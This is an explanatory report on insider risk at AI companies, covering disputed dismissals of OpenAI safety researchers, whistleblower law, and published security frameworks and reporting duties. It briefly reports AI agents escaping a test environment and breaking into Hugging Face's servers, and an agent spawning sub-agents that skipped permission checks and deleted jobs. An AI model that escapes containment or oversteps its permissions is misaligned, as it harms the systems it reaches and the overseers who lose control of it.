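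Exit interviews take the least effort of any measure, typically an hour of two people's time. The company can ask what the person was working on and what only they know how to do, and remind them which information is confidential. A specific reminder is more useful than a general one, since an honest person may not realise that the company considers a certain result secret. The reminder may also help in court, where the company has to show that it took reasonable steps to protect its secrets. But it does little to stop someone who intends to break the rules. xAI alleges that Li signed his certificate and violated it almost immediately.

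A person who has just lost their job without warning is unlikely to explain patiently how the storage system works. The company may do better to use the exit meeting only for security matters and hold any paid handover sessions a week or two later. By then the person will know that the company needs the answers, and may charge more for them.

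## Do security measures in a dispute also silence legitimate dissent?

An AI company can make theft harder by restricting what its staff know, monitoring what they copy and removing suspects without warning. The same measures may discourage employees from reporting that a model is dangerous. Most of the direct evidence from AI companies comes from two sets of disputed dismissals at OpenAI, in 2024 and 2026. The research on how fair treatment affects behaviour comes from other industries.

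### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI fired all three around 1 October.

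OpenAI first said it had dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the researchers had allegedly passed confidential material to an outside safety organisation.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking a story to the press about model designs that are harder to monitor. Korbak says he followed the company's policies on outside contacts as they stood while staff were still writing the rules for the METR investigation. Balesni was seeking agreement among AI companies to keep models' reasoning readable by humans. He says that board members and senior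 executives knew of this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. The three fear that their former colleagues are afraid to speak, because "conduct that was considered normal last month now constitutes grounds for sudden dismissal".

OpenAI answered the next day that it does not fire people for raising concerns and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026). It has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which summarises reporting by TechCrunch and CNBC, reports that OpenAI did not directly answer when asked which policies they had broken.

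More details emerged on 22 October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved app but said that using it was not the only reason for the firings. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs.

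The letter does not mention Signal, so OpenAI may be right that the letter leaves out something important. But all we can conclude from a disappearing message is that nobody can check what it contained. Redwood Research, where Greenblatt has worked, and METR had tested OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer, so some contact between OpenAI's staff and people in his circle was authorised.

Evidence on whether OpenAI was punishing their opinions is also limited. In September, all three had publicly called for AI companies to slow down or raised safety concerns. Balesni wrote afterwards that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). His claim goes further than the letter, which complains of unclear rules but does not accuse OpenAI of a motive. According to the letter, 394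 OpenAI employees signed a petition for pacing AI development. Nobody has reported a wider purge of the signers, so holding that opinion was probably not enough to get someone fired. Korbak and Balesni dealt with outside safety groups more than most of the signers did, and considered this part of their jobs.

### Access that nobody removed

Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but he was not given it in writing. Taking the badge at the meeting is standard advice for a high-risk departure, but withholding written reasons does nothing to protect a system.

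Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and she could not remove it herself. The executive's messages appeared unlabeled among her own in her inbox. When she opened a sensitive one by mistake, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

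If this is accurate, the unnecessary permission was a risk to OpenAI before anyone suspected Wang of anything, because anyone who stole her password could have read the executive's messages. It was also a risk to Wang, because a log of her opening a message can't show whether she did so by accident. An employee without the permission could not have opened a message by accident or been accused of doing so deliberately.

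The best evidence for her account would be her requests to IT and her message to the executive, which are presumably on OpenAI's systems. She lost access to those systems when she was fired, so she may be unable to produce these records. OpenAI could check them in an afternoon, but they would not show whether she had opened other messages. The company may also have evidence about her that it hasn't disclosed.

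Companies can prevent most such cases with little effort. Access to someone else's mailbox could expire after 30 days unless the mailbox's owner renews it, and the person with access could have a button to give it up. If only IT can remove a permission, an employee who asks for its removal should get a dated receipt and keep a copy outside the company's systems.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner worked on the team preparing to control AI systems more capable than people and was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Sam Altman five months earlier. The firings followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK, and it was unclear what the two had allegedly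 leaked.

That June, Aschenbrenner said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its model weights or research secrets. He said that he sent it to some board members after a security incident, and that human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so. By his account, a company lawyer later questioned him about his views, his loyalty and what he had done during the fight over Altman.

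He said the alleged leak was a document of his own ideas about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and he said that sharing safety ideas this way was normal at OpenAI. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said he was told that he was being fired, rather than just warned, because of the security memo.

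An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

Like Korbak and Balesni, Aschenbrenner said he had shared material with outside experts in a way his colleagues considered normal. His account is more specific than theirs, which makes it easier to judge. If the planning date was the only secret he shared, the punishment seems excessive, but OpenAI has not confirmed that he shared nothing else confidential. The timing also raises the question of whether the side that wins a leadership dispute investigates the other side's supporters more thoroughly than everyone else. His account of the lawyer's questions suggests that this could have happened, but no public evidence shows how OpenAI treated employees who had supported Altman and broken similar rules.

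### How secrecy and fear could add up

An employee who sees someone led out of the building for unclear reasons may decide it's safest to report nothing. Before the 2026 firings, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, described a similar "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about AI's risks, according to Fortune (2024). His complaint was about publication rules and lobbying, so it doesn't show that dismissals cause such an effect. For the 2026 case, the evidence is mainly the three researchers' account of how their colleagues feel, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff.

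Secrecy compounds the problem by reducing the number of people who could report a danger. If n people know about it, and each has an independent chance p of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With invented figures:

| | Each person has a 10% chance of reporting | Each person has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people know | 12% chance of silence | 36% |
| 5 people know | 59% | 77% |

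In this example, the chance that nobody reports the danger rises more when only five people know about it than when everyone is half as willing to report. Real colleagues influence each other, so one person's report may encourage others to come forward, and one dismissal may scare a whole team into silence. The restriction may still be worth having, since five people can leak less than twenty. But a company that adopts it needs each of those five to be more willing to speak up than before.

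Abrupt removal may also anger the person removed, and most of the saboteurs in the Secret Service and CERT study wanted revenge.

The main reply is that a company can't leave a suspected leaker with access to sensitive systems while it investigates. Muneeb Akhter needed only minutes to do serious damage, and a suspect with advance notice can also destroy evidence. Well-meaning leaks are risky too, because a researcher who sends a secret to a trusted friend can't control whom the friend tells or who hacks the friend's phone.

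This is a convincing case for suspending access at once, even for people who may turn out to be innocent. It is a much weaker case for dismissing them the same day or refusing to tell them afterwards what they did wrong. A company can cut off a person's credentials, keep paying them and decide about their job two weeks later. Even a paid suspension can frighten colleagues, especially if it drags on, but it leaves time to correct a mistake.

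### What research on fairness shows

Experiments and interviews outside AI support the idea that explanations and respectful treatment reduce harm. In 1990 the psychologist Jerald Greenberg reported on a manufacturer that had temporarily cut pay by 15% at two plants. Managers at one plant explained the reasons at length and expressed regret, while managers at the other made a brief announcement. Theft rose at both plants, but less where managers had given the full explanation. At a third plant, where pay did not change, theft stayed about the same.

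Greenberg, Allan Lind and others later interviewed nearly 1,000 people who had recently been fired or laid off. According to Joel Brockner's 2006 summary in Harvard Business Review, 1% of those who felt the process had been very fair sued for wrongful termination, compared with 17% of those who felt it had been unfair. Some of that gap may exist because people with stronger legal cases had good reason to think the process unfair, or because suing made people remember it as worse.

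Monitoring can also backfire. Chase Thiel and colleagues gave 200 American employees a task on which they could cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. Those who thought they were being watched cheated more. The researchers attribute this to surveillance making people feel less responsible for their conduct. The effect was weaker among people who felt that their employer treated them fairly.

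None of these studies measured the theft of model weights or sabotage by administrators. Factory workers taking tools home is weak evidence about whether an engineer would copy a model, and a lawsuit is a lawful way to pursue a grievance. The findings do make it likely that fair treatment reduces the motive to do harm. They don't support letting a dismissed person keep a working login, because none of the studies tested that.

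### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most relevant law for OpenAI and other developers in the state. Besides imposing security duties, it bars developers of the largest models from punishing employees who report certain dangers or violations, if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law's requirements for AI developers. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

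Whether the employee is protected also depends on whom they tell.

| Who receives the information | Protected by SB 53? |
|---|---|
| A manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem | Yes |
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Yes |
| An outside evaluator, such as METR | No |
| A journalist or the public | No |

By this test, SB 53 would not protect Korbak's messages to METR or Balesni's to other outside groups as whistleblowing, however good their reasons. Nor would it protect Wang for opening an email, since that was not a report to anyone. But the law could still help any of them who had also reported a qualifying danger internally. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway, for legitimate reasons. An unexplained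 claim of "misconduct" would be unlikely to meet that demanding standard.

Aschenbrenner's case shows how the law can protect one act in a dispute but not another. If the same events happened today, his memo to the board might be protected, provided that his job was one the law covers and the weaknesses he described posed a catastrophic risk. Sending a planning document to three outside researchers would not be protected. A company could fire someone in his position for sharing the document, and a court would have to decide whether the memo was part of the reason.

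SB 53 also requires the largest developers to let covered employees report anonymously within the company, and to tell them each month what the company is doing about their report. The law does not cover contractors. It does not entitle a dismissed employee to written reasons, or prevent a company from suspending someone's access during an honest investigation.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. California protects employees in any job who report suspected violations of law to the government or to a manager, but much dangerous AI research is legal. A federal statute gives people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover disclosure to an expert at another organisation.

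Many AI researchers have wanted broader protection. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter calling for a "right to warn". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that they said confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) describes the letter as a call for more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers. Among other things, the group wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. SB 53 covers reports to regulators and within the company, but not reports to an independent organisation, the kind of recipient at issue in the 2026 firings.

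Security monitoring also makes these laws harder to use. An employee who copies internal documents to show a regulator looks the same in the logs as one who copies them to sell. An employee who waits to be sure may be dismissed suddenly and left with no documents.

### Safeguards that serve both aims

Several inexpensive measures would protect a company's secrets and also make it harder to use security as a pretext for silencing dissent. No AI company is known to have tested them together in a leadership dispute, so the case for them rests on reasoning.

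Within a few days of suspending someone, the company would tell them in writing which rule it thinks they broke, when, and which document or account was involved. It can identify a secret file by number without repeating its contents, and it needn't reveal how it detected the breach. The person would then have a chance to answer before the company decides whether to dismiss them. Companies' lawyers often dislike written reasons because a plaintiff can use them in court, but clear reasons also help an employer that acted properly. The company could also share the explanation with colleagues, with the person's name removed, so that they know what is and isn't allowed.

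The company would preserve the access logs, messages and IT requests that could help the employee as well as those that could convict them. In Wang's case, this would include her requests to give up the mailbox. If personal phones are relevant, an outside examiner could search them only for agreed names and dates, and pass on only what matches. A security team that looks through a whole phone may find messages to a lawyer or a regulator, and employees who expect that will hesitate to send such messages.

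An independent reviewer from outside the management chain would check the evidence and could recommend reinstatement. OpenAI says its own investigation was thorough, but Bot Mutiny found no report of an outside review. The reviewer would need permission to see the secret material and would have to finish quickly, perhaps within two weeks. A reviewer hired by the winning side would have little credibility, so the board and the executives would have to agree on one before any leadership dispute. A biased reviewer could still make a purge look legitimate, which is a reason to publish at least the conclusion and the reviewer's terms of appointment.

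An employee who can report a danger only through a company account can't report it once the company disables that account. An outside hotline or a web address that needs no company login would avoid this. The employee could describe a document and say where it is stored, without copying it, and the person receiving the report could order the company to preserve it. The company could then keep strict limits on outgoing data without preventing anyone from reporting a danger.

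Companies also need rules for the ordinary contact with outside experts that led to the 2026 dispute. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors. Those contracts could specify who may discuss which subjects and require a messaging service that keeps a record. If Balesni and Korbak had used such a service and removed the sensitive details as carefully as they say, the saved messages would now be their best defence.

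## What have AI companies promised, and what does the law require?

AI companies don't publish most of their rules for withdrawing someone's access, but they do publish safety frameworks, some of which are now required by law. None of these frameworks or laws is known to contain a procedure for suddenly removing a leader, or for a dispute over who is in charge. They do contain promises about insiders in general, though Anthropic's main security standard leaves out the employees with the most access. This evidence comes directly from AI companies and legislators, but it shows only what companies have promised to do.

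### How Anthropic defines an insider

Anthropic has published more about insiders than its competitors have, so the gaps in its promises are easier to find. In 2023, its paper *Frontier Model Security* recommended that nobody have standing access to the most important systems, and that employees who need access ask a co-worker to approve it for a limited time. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, listed misuse by "compromised or malicious" internal users among the risks of deploying a model.

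Later versions of the policy set out the ASL-3 Security Standard, which applies to models that could seriously help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard is meant to protect these models' weights against most attackers, but not against certain insiders. Anthropic has changed both the list of excluded insiders and its reason for excluding them.

| Date | Insiders outside the standard | Anthropic's reason |
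|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state | The model would add little to a state's ability to do harm |
| May 2025 | Anyone who has access to systems that process weights or can request it, and anyone compromised by a state | Theft by the few employees capable of it would not significantly affect the risk |
| February 2026 | Insiders with such access, and those working for a state that targets Anthropic | Stopping them needs more security than Anthropic has achieved |
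| August 2026 | Sophisticated insiders | No leading AI developer can yet stop them |

The first row comes from a footnote in the March version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in which Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk". Six weeks later, Anthropic replaced that footnote with one that divides insiders into "basic" and "sophisticated". The categories depend on permissions rather than skill, so an engineer of ordinary ability counts as sophisticated if they can request access to the systems that hold the weights. The standard excludes sophisticated insiders, including the infrastructure engineers and researchers who could most easily copy a model during a leadership dispute.

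Anthropic made this change eight days before it announced that it had put the standard into effect for a new model, Claude Opus 4, so a sceptic might conclude that it had narrowed the standard to one it could meet. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records its stated reasons. For biological weapons, Anthropic was worried about large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards, which it thought more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of talking the model out of its safeguards) than through theft. For AI that automates research, it was worried about sabotage by the AI itself.

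This argument is reasonable if a thief would keep the weights private, but weaker if the thief would publish them, as someone did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023, because one employee could then give everyone a copy without safeguards. Having few possible thieves makes such a theft less likely but doesn't reduce the harm it would do.

In a February 2026 report on the risks of its models, Anthropic was more candid about why it excluded sophisticated insiders, writing that defending against them would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the next such report, finds the same exclusion and a statement that no leading AI developer currently meets that standard. Anthropic is poorly placed to know how well its rivals protect their weights, but it has little reason to understate its own security.

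The definition also leaves unclear how the standard applies to cloud providers. A critic's post, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, started an argument about whether the company met even the narrower standard. Part of the argument concerned executives at the cloud companies whose machines hold Claude's weights. If working for the host gives these executives authorised access, they count as sophisticated insiders and fall outside the standard. Otherwise, the standard requires Anthropic to be able to stop them, even though their companies own the hardware.

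### Controls that apply to excluded insiders

Anthropic does have controls on the insiders its standard excludes. In its May 2025 report on the standard, Anthropic describes a system that requires anyone who wants access to the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Companies that host its models must have equivalent protections, including some against their own insiders. So when Anthropic calls an insider "out of scope", it means that it doesn't promise to stop that person, who may still face several obstacles.

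The February 2026 report lists ten notable controls. Four of them would be useful in the hour after a dismissal:

- Staff with privileged cloud access have to prove their identity again every hour.
- Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems containing weights.
- Those systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even with a valid credential.
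- A cap on outgoing data slows any attempt to copy several terabytes.

Suppose Anthropic dismisses an engineer but forgets to cancel her cloud login. If the controls work as described, she would have to log in again within the hour, and she would need her work laptop and an approved network to do anything sensitive. A company could therefore make several mistakes on the day of a dismissal without losing the weights. The controls would do much less to stop two current engineers who want to help her. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic withheld caveats on six of the ten controls in the August report and did not say which six, so outsiders can't tell how many exceptions there are.

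The same report describes an accident that Anthropic's monitoring missed. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. The monitoring didn't cover the employee or the agents, so staff learned about the problem only when the jobs disappeared. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, though monitoring still doesn't cover all staff on sensitive clusters.

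Nobody intended harm in this case, but a dismissed or resentful engineer could start an agent in the same way, and the company might find it just as hard to learn what had happened. The case is among the few direct sources of evidence from an AI company about how well it can see what insiders do.

Anthropic aims to close this gap by 1 January 2027. Under its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (Anthropic, 2026), it would keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)". It also aims to make most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. Anthropic describes such goals as public targets on which it will grade itself, rather than firm commitments. If it succeeds, it should be able to review a departing person's recent activity much faster. The system would also give whoever controls it a powerful way to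 watch the other side in a leadership dispute, and the roadmap doesn't specify who would control it.

### The recommendation about chief executives

Anthropic recommends that AI companies guard against even their own chief executives, but this recommendation mainly concerns how staff use internal AI models. The current version of the policy, in force since July 2026, extends the same restrictions to technical staff with the most privileged access. Anthropic aims to ensure that even a malicious insider with the greatest possible access would get little help from the company's models in causing a catastrophe.

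This passage applies only once AI can replace a company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or has dramatically accelerated AI progress, which Anthropic's roadmap calls plausible as soon as early 2027. It is also a recommendation to the whole industry. The policy lists Anthropic's own plans in a separate column, which includes the monitoring goal but no promise to restrict the chief executive. Anthropic explains that it can't commit to the industry recommendations on its own, because if a careful company slowed down, the least careful ones would set the pace.

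That explanation makes sense for measures that would slow a company's research, but it is less convincing for limits on one executive. Requiring the chief executive to get a second approval before exporting weights would be a very small burden, and no rival would gain much from it. Anthropic's existing two-person rule may already apply to its chief executive, since it covers "any employee", but the published documents don't discuss what happens if the chief executive orders an exception.

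The policy also depends on the chief executive in ways that could matter during a dispute. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the company's risk reports and propose changes to the policy. The board must approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. Staff can file anonymous complaints if they think the company has broken the policy. At least one board member must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer, but the policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive. The board does get quarterly updates on all complaints.

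In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic made a useful promise to write procedures for security incidents involving model weights and to run practice exercises. The governance section of the 2026 policy has no equivalent. Anthropic may still run the exercises, and it covers incident response in a separate document written to comply with California's law.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other leading American developers have published less about insiders. The table covers only the framework versions listed in it, because these companies revise their frameworks often and California's law has required the largest developers to publish a framework since January 2026.

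| Framework | Insiders | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, April 2025 | No separate standard for those with privileged access | Access limited to what each job needs, monitoring, outside security audits |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3, September 2025 | Covered indirectly, through RAND's security levels | A recommended level for each dangerous ability |
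| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework*, version 1.1, February 2025 | Covered by limiting who has access | A small group of people for the riskiest models, protection against hacking and copying |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework*, August 2025 | Not a separate category | Security meant to stop a motivated thief who doesn't work for a state |

None of the four appears to mention dismissal, a contested board decision or an executive as a possible threat. They also don't appear to exclude insiders as explicitly as Anthropic does, but this doesn't mean they promise more, because a company that never defines which insiders it can stop has no need to list exceptions.

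For most types of dangerous ability, including help with biological weapons, Google DeepMind recommended security at about SL2 on RAND's scale. RAND doesn't address insiders until SL3, and Google DeepMind recommended that level or higher only for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research.

OpenAI's framework was clearer about who makes decisions. The chief executive, or someone they name, decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision. In a leadership dispute, this would at least give staff a written reason to listen to the board. But the framework concerns decisions about model safety, so it would be hard to argue that it covers an order to disable someone's account.

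METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features the companies' frameworks share, including conditions for halting development or deployment, the timing of tests, and plans for internal and external oversight. These features mostly concern what a model can do. The companies wrote the frameworks to manage dangerous models, so it isn't surprising that they didn't specify who may give orders about those models.

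### Industry advice, and the cuts at OpenAI

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives more practical advice on insiders. It recommends that AI companies:

- give staff only the access they need, and require several people to approve sensitive actions;
- keep accurate, current records of every employee's credentials, permissions and access to systems;
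- log what users do and look for unusual activity;
- label sensitive information;
- train staff to recognise insider threats, so that colleagues hold each other to account.

The advice on records would help most with a sudden removal. Clear labels would also have been useful in OpenAI's disputes with the safety researchers it dismissed. The Forum doesn't discuss how to dismiss someone, and it notes that its recommendations may not suit every company. It drew them from its members' published material and talks with their security experts, so they are some evidence of what the larger companies consider normal, but they don't show that any particular company follows them.

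OpenAI has had an insider risk team whose job included keeping model weights from leaking. In 2025 the company dismissed some of the team's members, according to a report by The Information summarised in Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. OpenAI confirmed the changes and said it needed to adapt to a wider range of threats as it grew.

This supports only limited conclusions, because Zafar doesn't report how many people left, how many stayed or whether another team took over their work. A company may become more secure by replacing several investigators with better software, and OpenAI was evidently still investigating insiders in 2026. But dismissing insider-risk staff is itself a risk, because they know which activity the company monitors and which it doesn't.

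### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, turned parts of these voluntary promises into legal duties. It applies most fully to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how the developer secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

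The words "internal parties" make it hard for a developer to ignore insiders altogether, and they cover executives as well as engineers. The law also covers modification, so it applies to someone who corrupts a model without copying it. The developer has to describe its practices, but the law doesn't set a minimum standard for them, so a company could comply by publishing weak protections and following them.

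The word "unauthorized" would be the hardest to apply in a leadership dispute. If a chief executive orders a copy of the weights an hour before the board dismisses him, the transfer may have been authorised when it began. If he orders it an hour after the vote and disputes the result, whether the transfer was authorised depends on who was in charge, and SB 53 provides no way to settle that.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that on 19 December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law. Anthropic put its legal commitments in a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers protecting weights and responding to incidents. It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. The recommendation about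 chief executives is in the voluntary policy, so California can't fine Anthropic for failing to follow it unless the company has made the same promise in the compliance framework.

This separation reflects an incentive the law creates for every developer. A company that publishes a detailed promise, such as closing all of a departing person's accounts within an hour, can face a penalty of up to $1 million if it breaks that promise, while a promise of "appropriate access controls" carries much less risk of a penalty. The law may therefore make published commitments more reliable but less specific.

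### Would anyone have to report a theft?

SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an engineer copied a company's best model and sold it to a competitor, California would not require a report unless somebody was hurt.

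New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that it will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and give them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered the theft of weights whenever the theft was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's and appear to have added California's requirement of death or injury. New York's deadline is therefore shorter than California's, but developers probably wouldn't have to report most thefts.

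Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and The Paypers describes it as similar to the New York law. If SB 315's definition of an incident also requires an injury, it will have the same gap.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Companies that sign the chapter agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days of learning about it, even if nobody has been hurt. The code gives the exfiltration of weights as an example of such a breach.

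The table applies these rules to four situations. The entries for New York assume that its definition matches California's.

| Event | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dismissed engineer copies the weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Probably no report | Report within 5 days |
| An insider deletes checkpoints or corrupts a training run | No report | Probably no report | Report if it is a serious cybersecurity breach |
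| One side of a leadership dispute locks out the other | No report | Probably no report | Report if it is a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Someone uses stolen weights in an attack that kills people | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report, with a deadline that depends on the harm |

A firing like Sam Altman's at OpenAI in 2023 would not require a report under any of these rules, since no one is known to have stolen or damaged anything. A lockout is the least clear case, because the managers who could report it may have lost access to the logs that prove it, and the people controlling the systems would say no breach had occurred.

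Federal securities rules also require companies listed on American stock exchanges, including Meta and Google's parent, to disclose a chief executive's departure within four business days. The companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. These rules could reveal a theft that California's law would miss, but they are meant to protect shareholders and don't require companies to report who still has access to a model.

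### The EU code's insider measures

The EU code is also more specific about prevention. Companies that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and must include insiders. Its measures include background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or who run the systems that control access to them. They also include training staff to recognise insider threats and isolating models so that they can't copy themselves to outside systems.

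The code has no measure for withdrawing a departing employee's access. Its general duties to manage and monitor access to weights presumably require companies to withdraw it, because a former employee with a working login is a clear failure of access control.

Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to follow the EU's AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and prompt reports of serious incidents. But the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death or serious damage to property, so it is less clear that Meta would have to report a theft that had not yet harmed anyone. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of their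 worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Who checks, and what silence means

Outside checks are limited. Anthropic pays for a yearly review of whether it followed its policy's procedures, but says the review doesn't judge the results. Outsiders must examine a full risk report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks, or if the report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version omits important information. California's law doesn't generally require an independent audit.

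Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The audits will be annual from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). How much they reveal about insiders will depend on what the auditors have to test. If auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, they will have no reason to check how quickly it closes accounts unless the framework addresses that.

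A company may have a termination procedure that its public framework omits. It has a good reason to keep the details private, because they could help a dismissed employee find gaps. There is indirect evidence that such procedures exist. In May 2025 Anthropic reported holding certificates for ISO 27001, an international security standard, and SOC 2, an American one. Auditors for both normally check whether a company removes access when people leave. But they usually test a sample of ordinary departures, which is little help in predicting what the security team would do if the board and the chief executive gave it opposite orders.

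Security is a weaker reason for companies to stay silent about some policies. For example, a company could publish a rule on whose instructions count in a leadership dispute without revealing any technical controls.

In the table, "no" means the public text has no known provision on the point. The entries for Illinois are based on the assumption that its law resembles California's.

| Commitment or duty | Covers insiders | Covers executives | Covers sudden removal | Checked by outsiders |
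|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Promises to stop only those without access to weight systems | Recommended to the industry, not promised | No | Procedures yearly, risk reports in some cases |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Through general access limits | No | No | Names outside security audits |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Through RAND's levels, for some models | No | No | No fixed duty |
| Meta, February 2025 | By limiting access | No | No | No fixed duty |
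| xAI, August 2025 | Not separately | No | No | No fixed duty |
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes, as advice | Not separately | No | Suggests audits |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | As "internal parties" | No | State can fine, no audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | Probably, as in California | Probably, as in California | No | State can fine |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Probably, as in California | Probably, as in California | No | Independent audit yearly from 2028 |
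| EU code | Yes | Not separately | No | European Commission oversees |
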